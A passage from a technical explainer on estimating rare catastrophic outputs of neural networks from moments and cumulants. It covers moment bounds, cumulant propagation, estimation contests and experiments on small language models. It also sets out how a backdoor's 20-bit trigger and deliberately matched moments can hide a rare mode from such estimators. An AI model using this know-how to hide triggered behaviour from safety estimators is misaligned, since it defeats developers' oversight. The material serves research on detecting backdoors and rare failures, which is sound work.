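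A rare mode can move the moments of a bounded output only by a limited amount. The k-th moment of a mixture is (1 − p) times the bulk's moment plus p times the mode's, so the mode changes it by p times the difference between the two. When every output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, that difference is at most 1, so no moment moves by more than p. Logits are unbounded, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Even for a probability, the relative change can be large. Suppose a model gives a harmful next word a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the bulk and nearly 1 in a mode with p = 10⁻⁶. The mode raises the mean by only about 10⁻⁶, but this makes the mean about 1,000 times as large.

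A catastrophe detector, the extreme case, outputs 0 or 1, so it behaves exactly like B. Every moment is p and every cumulant is about p. The mean alone gives the probability of catastrophe, so the difficulty is estimating it with small relative error. A method that estimates means to within 10⁻⁴ may be excellent for ordinary activations, but for a detector with p = 10⁻⁶ its error could be 100 times p.

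Rescaling the same detector's output can also make its cumulants huge. The output's standard deviation is about √p, or 0.001, and dividing by that number raises the third cumulant to about 1,000 and the fourth to about a million. So whether a cumulant shift is small depends on the units and the accuracy that the task requires.

The detector's mean also depends on how the network computes its input. If the detector returns 1 when X exceeds 8, its mean is P(X > 8), and we saw earlier that six exact cumulants of X gave a very poor estimate of this probability. In that case, we lack the detector's mean because we described X with too few cumulants.

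### Exact moments and a known shape

A few cumulants are also enough when they are exact and the form of the distribution is known. If we know that X is a standard normal variable plus a shift of d with probability p, only p and d are unknown, and the first two cumulants determine them. The normal moments of order one and two are p·d = 10⁻⁵ and p·d² = 10⁻⁴. Their ratio gives d = 10, and dividing 10⁻⁵ by 10 gives p = 10⁻⁶.

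Wu and Yang consider the more general case of two Gaussian components with unit variance and unknown centers, where the first three moments determine the three unknowns. They also show that the calculation can fail when the moments are estimates. If the estimated second normal moment is smaller than the square of the estimated mean, the equations have no solution, because no random shift could have such moments. This can happen even when each estimate is accurate by itself. When the data come from a single standard normal distribution, the probability of this failure approaches one half as the number of samples grows. Wu and Yang therefore adjust the estimates to the nearest possible set of moments before solving the equations.

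In the one-in-a-million example, very small errors have the same effect. If an estimator reports E[X²] as 1.0000 instead of 1.0001, an error of 0.01%, the second normal moment is zero and the equations have no solution. A slight error in the assumed shape would be just as harmful. If the variance of the bulk were 1.0001 and there were no mode, the second moment would be the same as with the mode. Only the mean, which the mode shifts by 0.00001, could then distinguish the two cases, and the bulk's mean could easily be off by that much too.

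### How much probability can hide behind matching moments?

We can also start with the cumulants and ask how large a mode they permit. Suppose that the first 2m moments of X equal those of a standard normal variable. This is equivalent to matching the first 2m cumulants, because each set determines the other. Let w be the probability that X is at least some value a. We want to find how large w can be without assuming anything else about the distribution's shape.

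The answer comes from a well-chosen polynomial. Let q have degree at most m, with q(a) = 1 and q(x) ≥ 1 for all x above a. Its square is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever X lies at or above a, so

w ≤ E[q(X)²].

The polynomial q² has degree at most 2m. Its average therefore depends only on the first 2m moments, and we can calculate it as if X were a standard normal variable Z.

Every such q gives a valid upper limit, and we want the lowest. Write q as a sum of Hermite polynomials, q = Σ cₖ Heₖ. Since these are orthogonal, E[q(Z)²] = Σ k!·cₖ². We have to make this as small as possible while keeping Σ cₖ Heₖ(a) equal to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice makes cₖ proportional to Heₖ(a)/k!, and the result is

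w ≤ 1 / Σ Heₖ(a)²/k!, summed over k = 0, 1, …, m.

This q stays above 1 beyond a as long as a is larger than every zero of Heₘ, which is true for the points and orders considered here.

The right-hand side is the Christoffel function evaluated at a. *The Christoffel-Darboux Kernel* (Simon, 2008) proves the corresponding limit for the probability at a single point under any distribution with finite moments. It attributes the ideas to Markov and Stieltjes, who were working from conjectures of Chebyshev. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses the same minimizing polynomial for Gaussians in any number of dimensions.

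With m = 1, only the mean and variance are known, and the limit is 1/(1 + a²), which is Cantelli's inequality. At a = 10, the limit is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A distribution with probability 1/101 at 10 and the rest at −0.1 reaches it. This distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but the output is 10 almost 1% of the time. For larger m, a distribution on m + 1 points also reaches the limit.

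The next table gives the limits for a standard normal's moments. The entry for six moments at 10 uses He₁(10) = 10, He₂(10) = 99 and He₃(10) = 970. The sum is 1 + 100 + 4,900.5 + 156,816.7, or about 161,818, and the entry is its reciprocal, 6.2 × 10⁻⁶.

| Matching moments | Largest probability at or above 8 | Largest probability at or above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
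| 6 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All (standard normal) | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |

A one-in-a-million probability concentrated at 10 is therefore compatible with six normal moments but not with eight. The mode in the running example is spread around 10, with about half of it below 10, so the column for 8 is more useful. Eight matching moments still allow a probability of 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ above 8, but ten rule it out.

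These limits describe the worst case. If the bulk is exactly Gaussian, a one-in-a-million mode at 10 shifts the sixth cumulant by 1, so the moments no longer match. They match only if the rest of the distribution changes to cancel the mode's effect at every order up to six. Nothing makes this cancellation happen by chance in a network, but the moments alone cannot rule it out.

### Hiding on purpose

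Someone may also arrange the cancellation deliberately. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, studies an adversary who replaces some of the examples in a training set, and a learner who tries to remove the bad examples using only low-order moments of the clean data. Li shows that the Christoffel function at a given point equals the largest amount of corruption that can be placed there while remaining consistent with the first 2m moments. Data analysts normally use this function to find outliers and treat points where it is large as typical, but those are the points where Li's adversary can hide the most corruption.

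In Li's example, an adversary corrupts one data point in 10,000 and places it 100 standard deviations from the center. Consistent with the p·dᵏ rule, the mean moves by 0.01 and the variance by 1, which equals the variance of the clean data. The fourth moment grows by 10⁴, whereas for the clean data it is a small constant. A method that allows for a variance of this size cannot single out the corruption, but one that checks the fourth moment can. More data does not help a method that checks only the mean and variance, because the limit comes from which moments it uses, not from errors in estimating them.

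For a standard normal variable, the formula also gives the farthest that a probability of one in a million can lie from the mean. With two matching moments, this distance is about 1,000 standard deviations. It drops to 38 with four, 13.5 with six and 8.5 with eight, so each added pair of moments reduces it by less. Li finds that for other distributions too, the distance with 2m matching moments grows in proportion to η raised to the power −1/(2m) as the hidden probability η becomes small.

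Li's barriers apply only to methods whose sole information about the clean distribution is its moments up to a fixed order. A method with other information can do better, just as the person who knew the shape of the mixture could recover p and d from two numbers.

### What six exact cumulants leave open

We can now check whether the estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹³ failed because of the series or because of the information used in it. The first six cumulants of X in the running example differ slightly from those of a standard normal variable, so we repeat the calculation with the moments of X. These moments allow a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ that X is 8 or more, about 29 times the true value.

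The smallest possible probability of an output above 8 is zero, because a distribution on four points, the largest about 3.1, has the same first seven moments as X. It comes from Gaussian quadrature, which replaces a distribution with a few points while keeping its low-order moments. Simon shows how to construct such points from orthogonal polynomials, of which the Hermite polynomials are the standard normal case. An analyst who knew the first six cumulants exactly, and nothing else, therefore could not tell whether an output above 8 occurs once in 36,000 runs or never. The true probability and the series estimate both lie within the range of possible probabilities, and no formula could narrow that range without an assumption about the distribution's shape.

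Li uses the same construction to show that low-order moments may not be enough to establish that any probability lies far from the center. A distribution on four points between −2.33 and 2.33 matches the first seven moments of a standard normal variable, which exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. Those moments are therefore consistent with no output beyond 2.33. Moments can still limit how much probability lies in the tail. For safety, this upper limit matters more than a lower one because a developer wants assurance that catastrophes are rare.

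Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, found that a finite set of moments determines very little about the center of a distribution but constrains the tail much more sharply. For example, even when 60 moments match those of a standard normal, the formula above allows a probability of 0.22 at the single point a = 0, where the normal has probability zero. A distribution on 31 points reaches 0.22. Portnoy (2014), in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions*, took up their question of how far from normal such a distribution can be.

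Known moments constrain the tail tightly only in comparison with the center. At 10 standard deviations, twelve moments lower the upper limit on the tail probability to about one in a billion, but the Gaussian probability is another 14 orders of magnitude smaller. Eight or ten moments may be enough if the acceptable risk is one in a million, but the formula requires many more if it is 10⁻¹⁸.

Such a limit can work with imperfect moments, and the highest one can be quite rough. With eight moments and a = 10, the eighth moment has a weight of about 10⁻⁸ in the average of q². If the first seven moments are exact but the eighth is really as high as 175, instead of the standard normal value of 105, the limit rises from 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶. It still excludes a one-in-a-million probability at or above 10, because an actual mode of that size would raise the eighth moment even further, to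 more than double its normal value. The limit therefore tolerates a two-thirds error in the eighth moment, whereas an error of 0.01% in the second was enough to make the calculation that recovered p and d fail.

Eight moments are easy to compute for a single output whose distribution we know. An estimator that works from a network's weights has to derive them from earlier layers, which have far too many eighth-order cumulants to store. A mode in those layers may also stand out only in a combination of units that nobody has examined.

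## Where does a rare mode get lost when cumulants are carried through a network?

An estimator that works from the weights has to derive the output's cumulants one layer at a time. Wu and colleagues do this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input vector X by a weight matrix W to get Z = WX, then applies an activation function g to each entry of Z. The result, g(Z), is the next layer's input. A common choice of g is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The estimator can compute the cumulants of Z exactly from those of X, but it has to approximate the cumulants of g(Z), and that approximation can lose a rare mode.

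### One layer at a time

Wu and colleagues start from independent standard normal inputs. Their covariance matrix is the identity, and all their other cumulants are zero. Each entry of Z is a weighted sum of the entries of X, so a third-order cumulant of Z is a sum over all third-order cumulants of X, each multiplied by three weights. The other orders work the same way. For a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ this gives

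mean of Z = Wμ

covariance of Z = WΣWᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. These formulas are exact for any distribution.

The activation function is harder, because g(Z) is generally not Gaussian even when Z is. Take one entry of Z with mean μ and variance σ², and let Y be a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance. We can expand g in the Hermite polynomials from the previous section:

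g(z) = Σ aₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ) / k!, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here a₀ is the average of g(Y), and aₖ is the average of the k-th derivative of g at Y. For a ReLU, a₀ is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x.

If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, the product of a Hermite polynomial in one and a Hermite polynomial in the other averages to zero unless both have the same order. The covariance after the activation function is therefore

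Cov[g(Zᵢ), g(Zⱼ)] = Σ aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

For two different neurons in a wide random network, the first term is usually enough. Their covariance is typically of order 1/√n, which is 1/16 at a width of 256. For ReLUs with standard normal inputs, a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is about 0.4, so the first term is 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003.

The same shortcut fails for the variance of a single neuron, where i = j and the covariance in the formula is 1. The first term is then 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341, a 27% error that widening the network does not reduce. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by also expanding powers of g, which lets them compute the variance directly as E[g(Y)²] − E[g(Y)]². More generally, they first estimate power cumulants, which are joint cumulants of powers of different neurons' outputs, and then convert these into ordinary cumulants.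 When they removed this adjustment and another one described below, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

For K = 2, the whole procedure is short:

1. Set the means to 0 and the covariance matrix to the identity.
2. Multiply by the weights, using the two exact formulas above.
3. Replace each mean by E[g(Y)], each variance by E[g(Y)²] − E[g(Y)]², and each covariance between different neurons by the first term of the series.
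4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, then multiply by the last weight matrix and return the means.

In a network with one hidden layer, this gives the exact mean output because the values entering the activation functions are Gaussian. From the second hidden layer on, the values entering the activation functions are no longer Gaussian.

With a higher K, the estimator corrects for this. The mean after the activation function becomes

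E[g(Z)] = a₀ + a₃κ₃/3! + a₄κ₄/4! + …

where κ₃ and κ₄ are cumulants of Z, and later terms can also contain products of cumulants. If Z has mean 0 and variance 1 and g is a detector that returns 1 above 8, then aₖ is Heₖ₋₁(8)φ(8), and this is the series that gave such poor estimates of the tail in the previous section. Cumulant propagation uses a series of this kind at every activation function and cuts it off after a few terms.

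Wu's (2025) thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, which includes the earlier work with Hilton, distinguishes two kinds of step in such methods. A deduction computes the next state exactly, and a projection replaces that state with a simpler one. Without the projections the final answer would be exact, but the intermediate states would usually be too complicated to compute. In covariance propagation, the projection replaces the true distribution of a layer's activations with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. Computing the exact covariance of two ReLUs involves a two-dimensional Gaussian integral that has no closed form. One way to avoid this integral is to apply the ReLUs to one neuron at a time and project back to a Gaussian after each. Wu expects this version, which projects more often, to be less accurate.

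### Accuracy and cost in wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that the method works for wide networks with random weights. They fix the number of hidden layers L, use polynomial activation functions, and draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. As the width n grows, the mean squared error of the estimated mean output is then at most of order

1/nᴷ.

They believe the proof can be extended to other activation functions, such as ReLU. They conjecture that the error grows with depth like (L/n)ᴷ, up to a constant.

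The result depends on the high-order cumulants of Z being small. We can see why they are small in a simplified case where a neuron adds up n independent inputs of similar size, with random weights of size about 1/√n. By the rules in the previous section, an input with weight w contributes wʳ times its own r-th cumulant, so the r-th cumulant of the sum has n terms of size n^(−r/2). If r is even, all the factors wʳ are positive and the total is of order n^(1 − r/2). If r is odd, the factors have random signs and partly cancel, which leaves n^((1 − r)/2). For r > 2, both shrink as the network gets wider, so the sum becomes more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts.

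The inputs to later layers are not independent, but Wu and colleagues show that the cumulants still shrink at these rates:

| Cumulant of Z | Typical size | At width 256, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | n^(−1/2) | 0.06 |
| Third order | n^(−1) | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, one neuron taken four times | n^(−1) | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, four different neurons | n^(−3/2) | 0.0002 |

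Fourth-order cumulants that involve a single neuron, or two neurons twice each, are as large as the third-order ones, so an estimator with K = 3 cannot just drop them. Wu and colleagues therefore make their other adjustment when K is odd, also keeping one number that summarizes these larger cumulants of the next order.

The largest part of the computation is multiplying the tables of cumulants by the weights, which takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer in the basic version. From K = 3 on, storing the highest-order table in a more compact, factorized form reduces this to about nᴷ without changing the answer, but the total number of operations then grows with L² instead of L. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers and K = 3, the two largest terms in the operation counts come to about 57 billion for the basic version and 11 billion for the factorized one. This is about a fivefold saving,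 and it grows with n.

Sampling takes about nᴷ runs of about n² operations each to reach an error of order 1/nᴷ, or about nᴷ⁺² operations in total. For a target error between two powers of 1/n, the estimator has to use the higher K and loses part of its advantage over sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that, for every target, the basic version matches sampling, and that the factorized version needs fewer operations by a factor of about n if the target is 1/n² or smaller.

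This accuracy is impressive for an ordinary mean, but the estimate may still miss a rare mode. If we set the unknown constant to 1, the typical error at a width of 256 is 0.004 for K = 2, 0.00024 for K = 3 and 0.000015 for K = 4. The one-in-a-million mode at 10 standard deviations moves the mean by only 0.00001. For a detector with p = 10⁻⁶, even K = 5 would leave an error about as large as p. The actual error may be much smaller or larger. The theorem bounds only the average error over random draws of the weights, so it gives no guarantee for a network whose weights someone has chosen.

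### A 20-bit trigger

Let us choose some weights, then, and follow a rare mode through the network. Suppose that part of the input consists of 20 independent fair bits and that the trigger is one particular pattern of these bits. A neuron adds up the number of bits that match the pattern; call this number S. It outputs T = 1 if S is above 19.5 and T = 0 otherwise, so it fires only on a complete match, which has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The next layer computes

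X = Z + 10T

where Z is now a standard normal variable that the network computes from the rest of the input. This is the running example with almost the same p. As before, an output above 8 is a catastrophe.

| Quantity | True value | Covariance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of S | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of S | 5 | 5 |
| Mean of T | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean of X | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ |
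| Variance of X | 1.0001 | 1.001 |
| P(X > 8) | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The estimator computes the mean and variance of S correctly but then treats S as Gaussian. A Gaussian variable with mean 10 and variance 5 exceeds 19.5 with probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate for the trigger neuron is about 11 times too high. The estimate also depends on where the threshold lies between 19 and 20, even though the neuron behaves the same for any threshold in this range because S is always a whole number. Moving the threshold up across the range changes the estimate from 30 times too high to 4 times too high.

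Going to fourth order does not fix this. The third cumulant of S is zero and the fourth is −2.5. With the fourth-order correction, the estimated probability that the neuron fires becomes −2 × 10⁻⁶, which is impossible.

Even so, an estimate 11 times too high would be useful to a tester, because it would put the firing rate at about once in 100,000 runs rather than, say, once in 10¹⁵. The mode is lost at the next step, when the estimator replaces T, which is always 0 or 1, with a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance are both 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. Its standard deviation is 0.0033, so the value 1 lies about 305 standard deviations from the mean and has practically no chance of occurring. In this approximation, the trigger neuron always adds a tiny amount of noise to the output and never adds 10. The predicted chance that the output exceeds 8 is therefore too low by a factor of about 1.4 billion.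 As in the previous section, knowing the exact mean and variance would not help.

This estimate is excellent by mean squared error. It gets the mean of X wrong by about 0.0001, so the squared error is about 10⁻⁸, which is below 1/n³ for a width of n = 256. An estimate can therefore have a small error in the mean and still miss the catastrophe almost completely.

The result also depends on where in the network we read off the probability. Wu gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard normal x, and expects covariance propagation to do better than sampling at estimating how often the output exceeds 1. If we read off the probability before the last projection, which replaces the ReLU's output with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, we get the exact answer, the probability that x exceeds 11, which is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. After that projection, an output of 1 is more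 than two trillion standard deviations from the mean. Covariance propagation can therefore handle a rare event in the tail of a truly Gaussian distribution, if the estimator reads off the probability before projecting again.

### Two layers that compute the same thing

Summarizing one layer at a time also discards how the network computed each number. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a function h that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer of a small network takes an input x and outputs both x and y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the result equals y. The two values always match, so the network always returns 1.

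An estimator's summary of the first layer describes x and a bit y that equals 1 with probability 0.5. If h is complicated enough, the summary contains no relation between x and y, so the estimator models y as an independent coin flip. At the second layer, it compares this coin flip with another and estimates that they agree with probability 0.5.

Parity is a simple function that behaves this way. Let x consist of 20 fair bits, each written as −1 or 1, and let y be their product. Any 20 of these 21 variables are independent, so every joint cumulant up to order 20 is zero. The cumulant of order 21 that involves all the bits and y is nonzero. An estimator with any K up to 20 would therefore miss the connection between x and y, even if it computed every cumulant exactly. The projection discards the relation between the variables, although each has the right distribution by itself, whereas in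 the trigger example it discarded the shape of one neuron's output.

Errors of this kind can be much larger than a factor of two. Suppose a catastrophe happens when 20 such comparisons, each with its own function and its own part of the input, all return 1. The estimate is then 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, but the catastrophe happens on every run.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that an estimator could detect that both layers depend on the same value h(x). The estimator would then have to describe all layers together. If the description is a probability distribution that allows only combinations of activations that some real input produces, it corresponds to a distribution of inputs, and the estimate is exact for those inputs. However, this restriction rules out some sensible estimates. Suppose a function on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one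 input, and nobody can tell which in a reasonable time. A sensible estimate of its average is 2⁻¹⁰¹. An estimate derived from real inputs can be above zero only if it includes the input on which the function is 1, and finding that input is too hard. If the distribution also allows impossible combinations of activations, the estimator may predict that a network's internal consistency checks sometimes fail, although they never do.

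The center therefore suggests that an estimator might work directly with a set of moments, even if no distribution has exactly those moments. Cumulant propagation with K above 2 already does something similar, as the negative probability in the trigger example shows.

### Features that matter only in the tail

Another remedy would be to replace the Gaussian with a richer model of the activations. The Alignment Research Center describes one that represents a layer's activations as a sum of features, each a direction in activation space with its own distribution of strengths. Researchers often look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a few directions at a time. If catastrophic inputs are rare, the autoencoder's training data will probably contain none. The center's version instead uses the model of the previous layer to calculate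 how well the features fit, without samples, so in principle it can account for very rare inputs.

Whether it does so depends on how it measures the fit. The center uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true density P and a model Q, this is

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ln(P(x)/Q(x))], for x drawn from P.

The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as P has the smallest divergence of any Gaussian. The Gaussian that replaced the trigger neuron's output was therefore the best available by this measure.

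The divergence is an average over P, so an event with probability p counts in proportion to p. In the running example, suppose Q describes the bulk perfectly but leaves out the mode. On outputs from the mode, ln(P/Q) averages d²/2 − ln(1/p), which is 50 − 13.8, or about 36. Only one output in a million comes from the mode, so these outputs add about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the divergence. A 1.2% error in the bulk's variance would add as much. A fitting procedure with room for only one more feature would therefore reduce the divergence more by correcting a 2% error in the bulk's variance than by adding the mode.

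The center makes the same point with a "lethality" feature, which would be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs. The center wants to replace the divergence with a measure that gives more weight to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, but defining one is an open problem. As with the variance, the difficulty disappears if the mode is far enough away. At 1,000 standard deviations, leaving the mode out would add about 0.5 to the divergence, so the procedure would be very unlikely to omit it.

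### Why trained weights are different

In a random network, a rare mode's effects on different neurons mostly cancel when the next layer adds them up. Suppose that a mode with p = 10⁻⁶ raises each of 256 neurons by one standard deviation, and that the neurons are otherwise independent. The mode changes each neuron's third cumulant by only about 10⁻⁶. A neuron in the next layer sums the 256 values with weights of 1/16 or −1/16, so without the mode the sum has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the signs. If the signs are random, the mode typically moves the sum by about one standard deviation. If all the signs are the same, it moves the sum by 256/16, or 16 standard deviations.

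The joint cumulants add up in the same way. The mode changes nearly all of the first layer's third-order cumulants by about a millionth. With equal signs, these changes combine to move the third cumulant of the sum by 0.004, which is 4,096 times the change in any single neuron. Random draws almost never produce 256 equal signs. Training can produce weights whose effects add up like this, because it repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's performance on the training data. A backdoor has to carry its signal from the trigger to the output, so we should expect some weights in a backdoored model to reinforce that signal.

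The center compares this with a problem from logic. A formula consists of many clauses, each with three conditions, and a condition requires a particular variable to be true or to be false. A clause is true if at least one of its conditions holds. If the variables are set at random, a clause with three different variables is true with probability 7/8, so for 100 clauses the presumption of independence puts the probability that all are true at (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This estimate is exactly right on average when the required values are chosen at random. But if someone chose a formula in which every clause contains the condition that the first variable is true, all 100 clauses would hold at least half of the time. The center warns that treating a trained network as a random one would likewise give a "terrible estimate" of how often it behaves catastrophically.

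Wu and colleagues claim good guarantees only for untrained networks. For trained networks, they suggest treating the weights as a random part plus a structured part that training has selected. The estimator could still ignore most high-order cumulants of the random part, but it would have to track the particular ones that the structure makes large. They think identifying the structure will probably require access to the training trajectory (how the weights changed during training). For a network designed to defeat the estimator, it would probably require access to the process that selected the weights.

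No such method exists yet. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but the contest still uses random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the center, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

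## How have cumulant-based estimates of rare events fared in tests?

Two experiments that compared such estimates with measured probabilities had different results. On wide networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that cumulant propagation estimated the probabilities of rare events far better than sampling. On small trained language models, Wu and Hilton found in 2024 that extrapolating from a model's activations was only modestly better than sampling, and worse than searching for the inputs that cause the rare output.

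### Random networks with a threshold at 3

Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last activation function with a detector that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They estimated the detector's mean, which is the probability of exceeding 3, by cumulant propagation with K = 3. They gave sampling a similar amount of computation, which was enough for N = 5,695 runs. Using 205 random seeds, they grouped the cases by true probability, one group per power of ten, and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the root mean squared probability. They compared cumulant propagation with four baselines:

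- Sampling returns the share of runs in which the input exceeds 3.
- Gaussian extrapolation uses the runs to estimate the mean and variance of the detector's input, then returns the probability that a Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 3.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from the runs, and applies the same correction at the detector as cumulant propagation does.
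- The last baseline always answers zero, so its relative error is always 100%.

Answering zero is better than sampling once the true probability falls below 1/N, which here is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At a probability 100 times lower, sampling finds nothing in 99% of attempts and returns zero. In the other 1%, it finds one case and returns 1/5,695, which is 100 times too high. These rare overestimates bring its root mean squared error to about ten times the true probability. At the same probability, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It remained better than every baseline until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For smaller probabilities, no method was clearly better than answering zero.

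For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant extrapolation came second and Gaussian extrapolation third, followed by always estimating zero and then sampling. Gaussian extrapolation did about equally well when Wu and colleagues took the mean and variance from cumulant propagation instead of from samples. Most of its error therefore came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants.

Estimates of rare events depend heavily on the third cumulant, as the Hermite series from section 3 shows. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 4.75 standard deviations with a probability of about one in a million. At that distance, with the variance scaled to 1, the third-order term changes the estimate by a fraction equal to 17.8 times the third cumulant, so a third cumulant of only 0.05 nearly doubles the estimate. The third cumulant is hard to measure accurately enough by sampling. With 5,695 samples from a nearly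 Gaussian distribution, its standard error is about √(6/5,695), or 0.032, which alone causes an error of 58% in a one-in-a-million estimate. Cumulant propagation computed the third cumulant more accurately.

The same calculation suggests why the method eventually fails. At 5.5 standard deviations, where the Gaussian probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, the factor rises from 17.8 to 28. An error of 0.036 in the third cumulant therefore changes the estimate by as much as the Gaussian probability, and the omitted higher-order terms also matter more.

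All these events lie in the tail of a single, nearly Gaussian distribution. In a very wide network of this kind, the detector's input has a standard deviation of about 0.9 and a mean that differs from neuron to neuron. If the mean is 0, the threshold is 3.4 standard deviations away, and the probability of exceeding it is about 0.0004. If the mean is −1.2, the probability is about one in a million. The experiment therefore tests how well three cumulants describe the tail of that distribution.

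### The effect of depth

Having only four hidden layers also helped. Wu and colleagues estimated ordinary means at width 256 and compared the faster versions of their method with sampling, using the same amount of computation. The faster versions had around 1,000 times less squared error with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 times less with four, but they did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers and K = 4. Their error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas depth does not increase the error of sampling.

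The Alignment Research Center started the White-Box Estimation Challenge partly because of this weakness. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the mean output of each last-layer neuron within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks of the same width with 32 layers, four times as much computation, and a total prize pool of more than $150,000.

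At that depth, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organizers therefore made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to give methods based on cumulant propagation a better chance. If the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, this change reduces it by a factor of 512 for K = 3. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet.

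A participant measured how width and depth trade off and posted the results in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. Each entry below is the squared error of an analytic estimate divided by that of sampling with the same amount of computation, so the analytic estimate is more accurate when the entry is below 1.

| Layers | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
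|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

The Phase 1 networks (width 256, 32 layers) are almost exactly at the break-even point. The 95% confidence interval for that entry is 0.75 to 1.38. The figures are medians because a few networks had very large errors.

Another contest participant, Pepper (2026), reports in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* that an estimator combining cumulant formulas with learned corrections did clearly worse than sampling at this size. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the paper's text. For the same number of operations, the estimator's squared error was about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do. Carrying every third-order cumulant through the network would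 have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire budget, so Pepper used a smaller table, which tracked the true cumulants much less closely in the deep layers.

Pepper also gave the estimator the true third and fourth cumulants of each neuron. The squared error fell by a factor of 500, which suggests that a few cumulants are enough to estimate an ordinary mean in a deep network, and that the difficulty is computing them from the weights. In the last layer, the third cumulant of a typical neuron had a magnitude of about 0.43, with the variance scaled to 1. At 4.75 standard deviations, the third-order term would be more than seven times the Gaussian probability it is meant to correct. The contest does not score rare events, but estimates of them would be much more fragile at this depth than estimates of means.

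Cumulant propagation has been more competitive in Phase 2. In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo describes a K = 3 estimator that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard and used about a quarter of the computing budget.

### Small trained language models

Wu and Hilton's earlier experiment used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These had one, two or four layers, and their developers had trained them on web text and computer code. The models choose from a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and Wu and Hilton always took the most likely next token as the output. They wanted to estimate the probability that a model outputs a target token t on an input drawn from a distribution D.

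Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. These included strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, Spanish tokens, Python code that begins with "if", and a pattern of letters and words for the model to continue. They drew each token independently, so most inputs made no sense as text. They developed their methods on four distributions and finalized them before trying the other four, where the results were similar.

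To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all such tokens when there were fewer. Measurements at the lower end are rough because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many runs, which gives a relative standard error of almost 50%.

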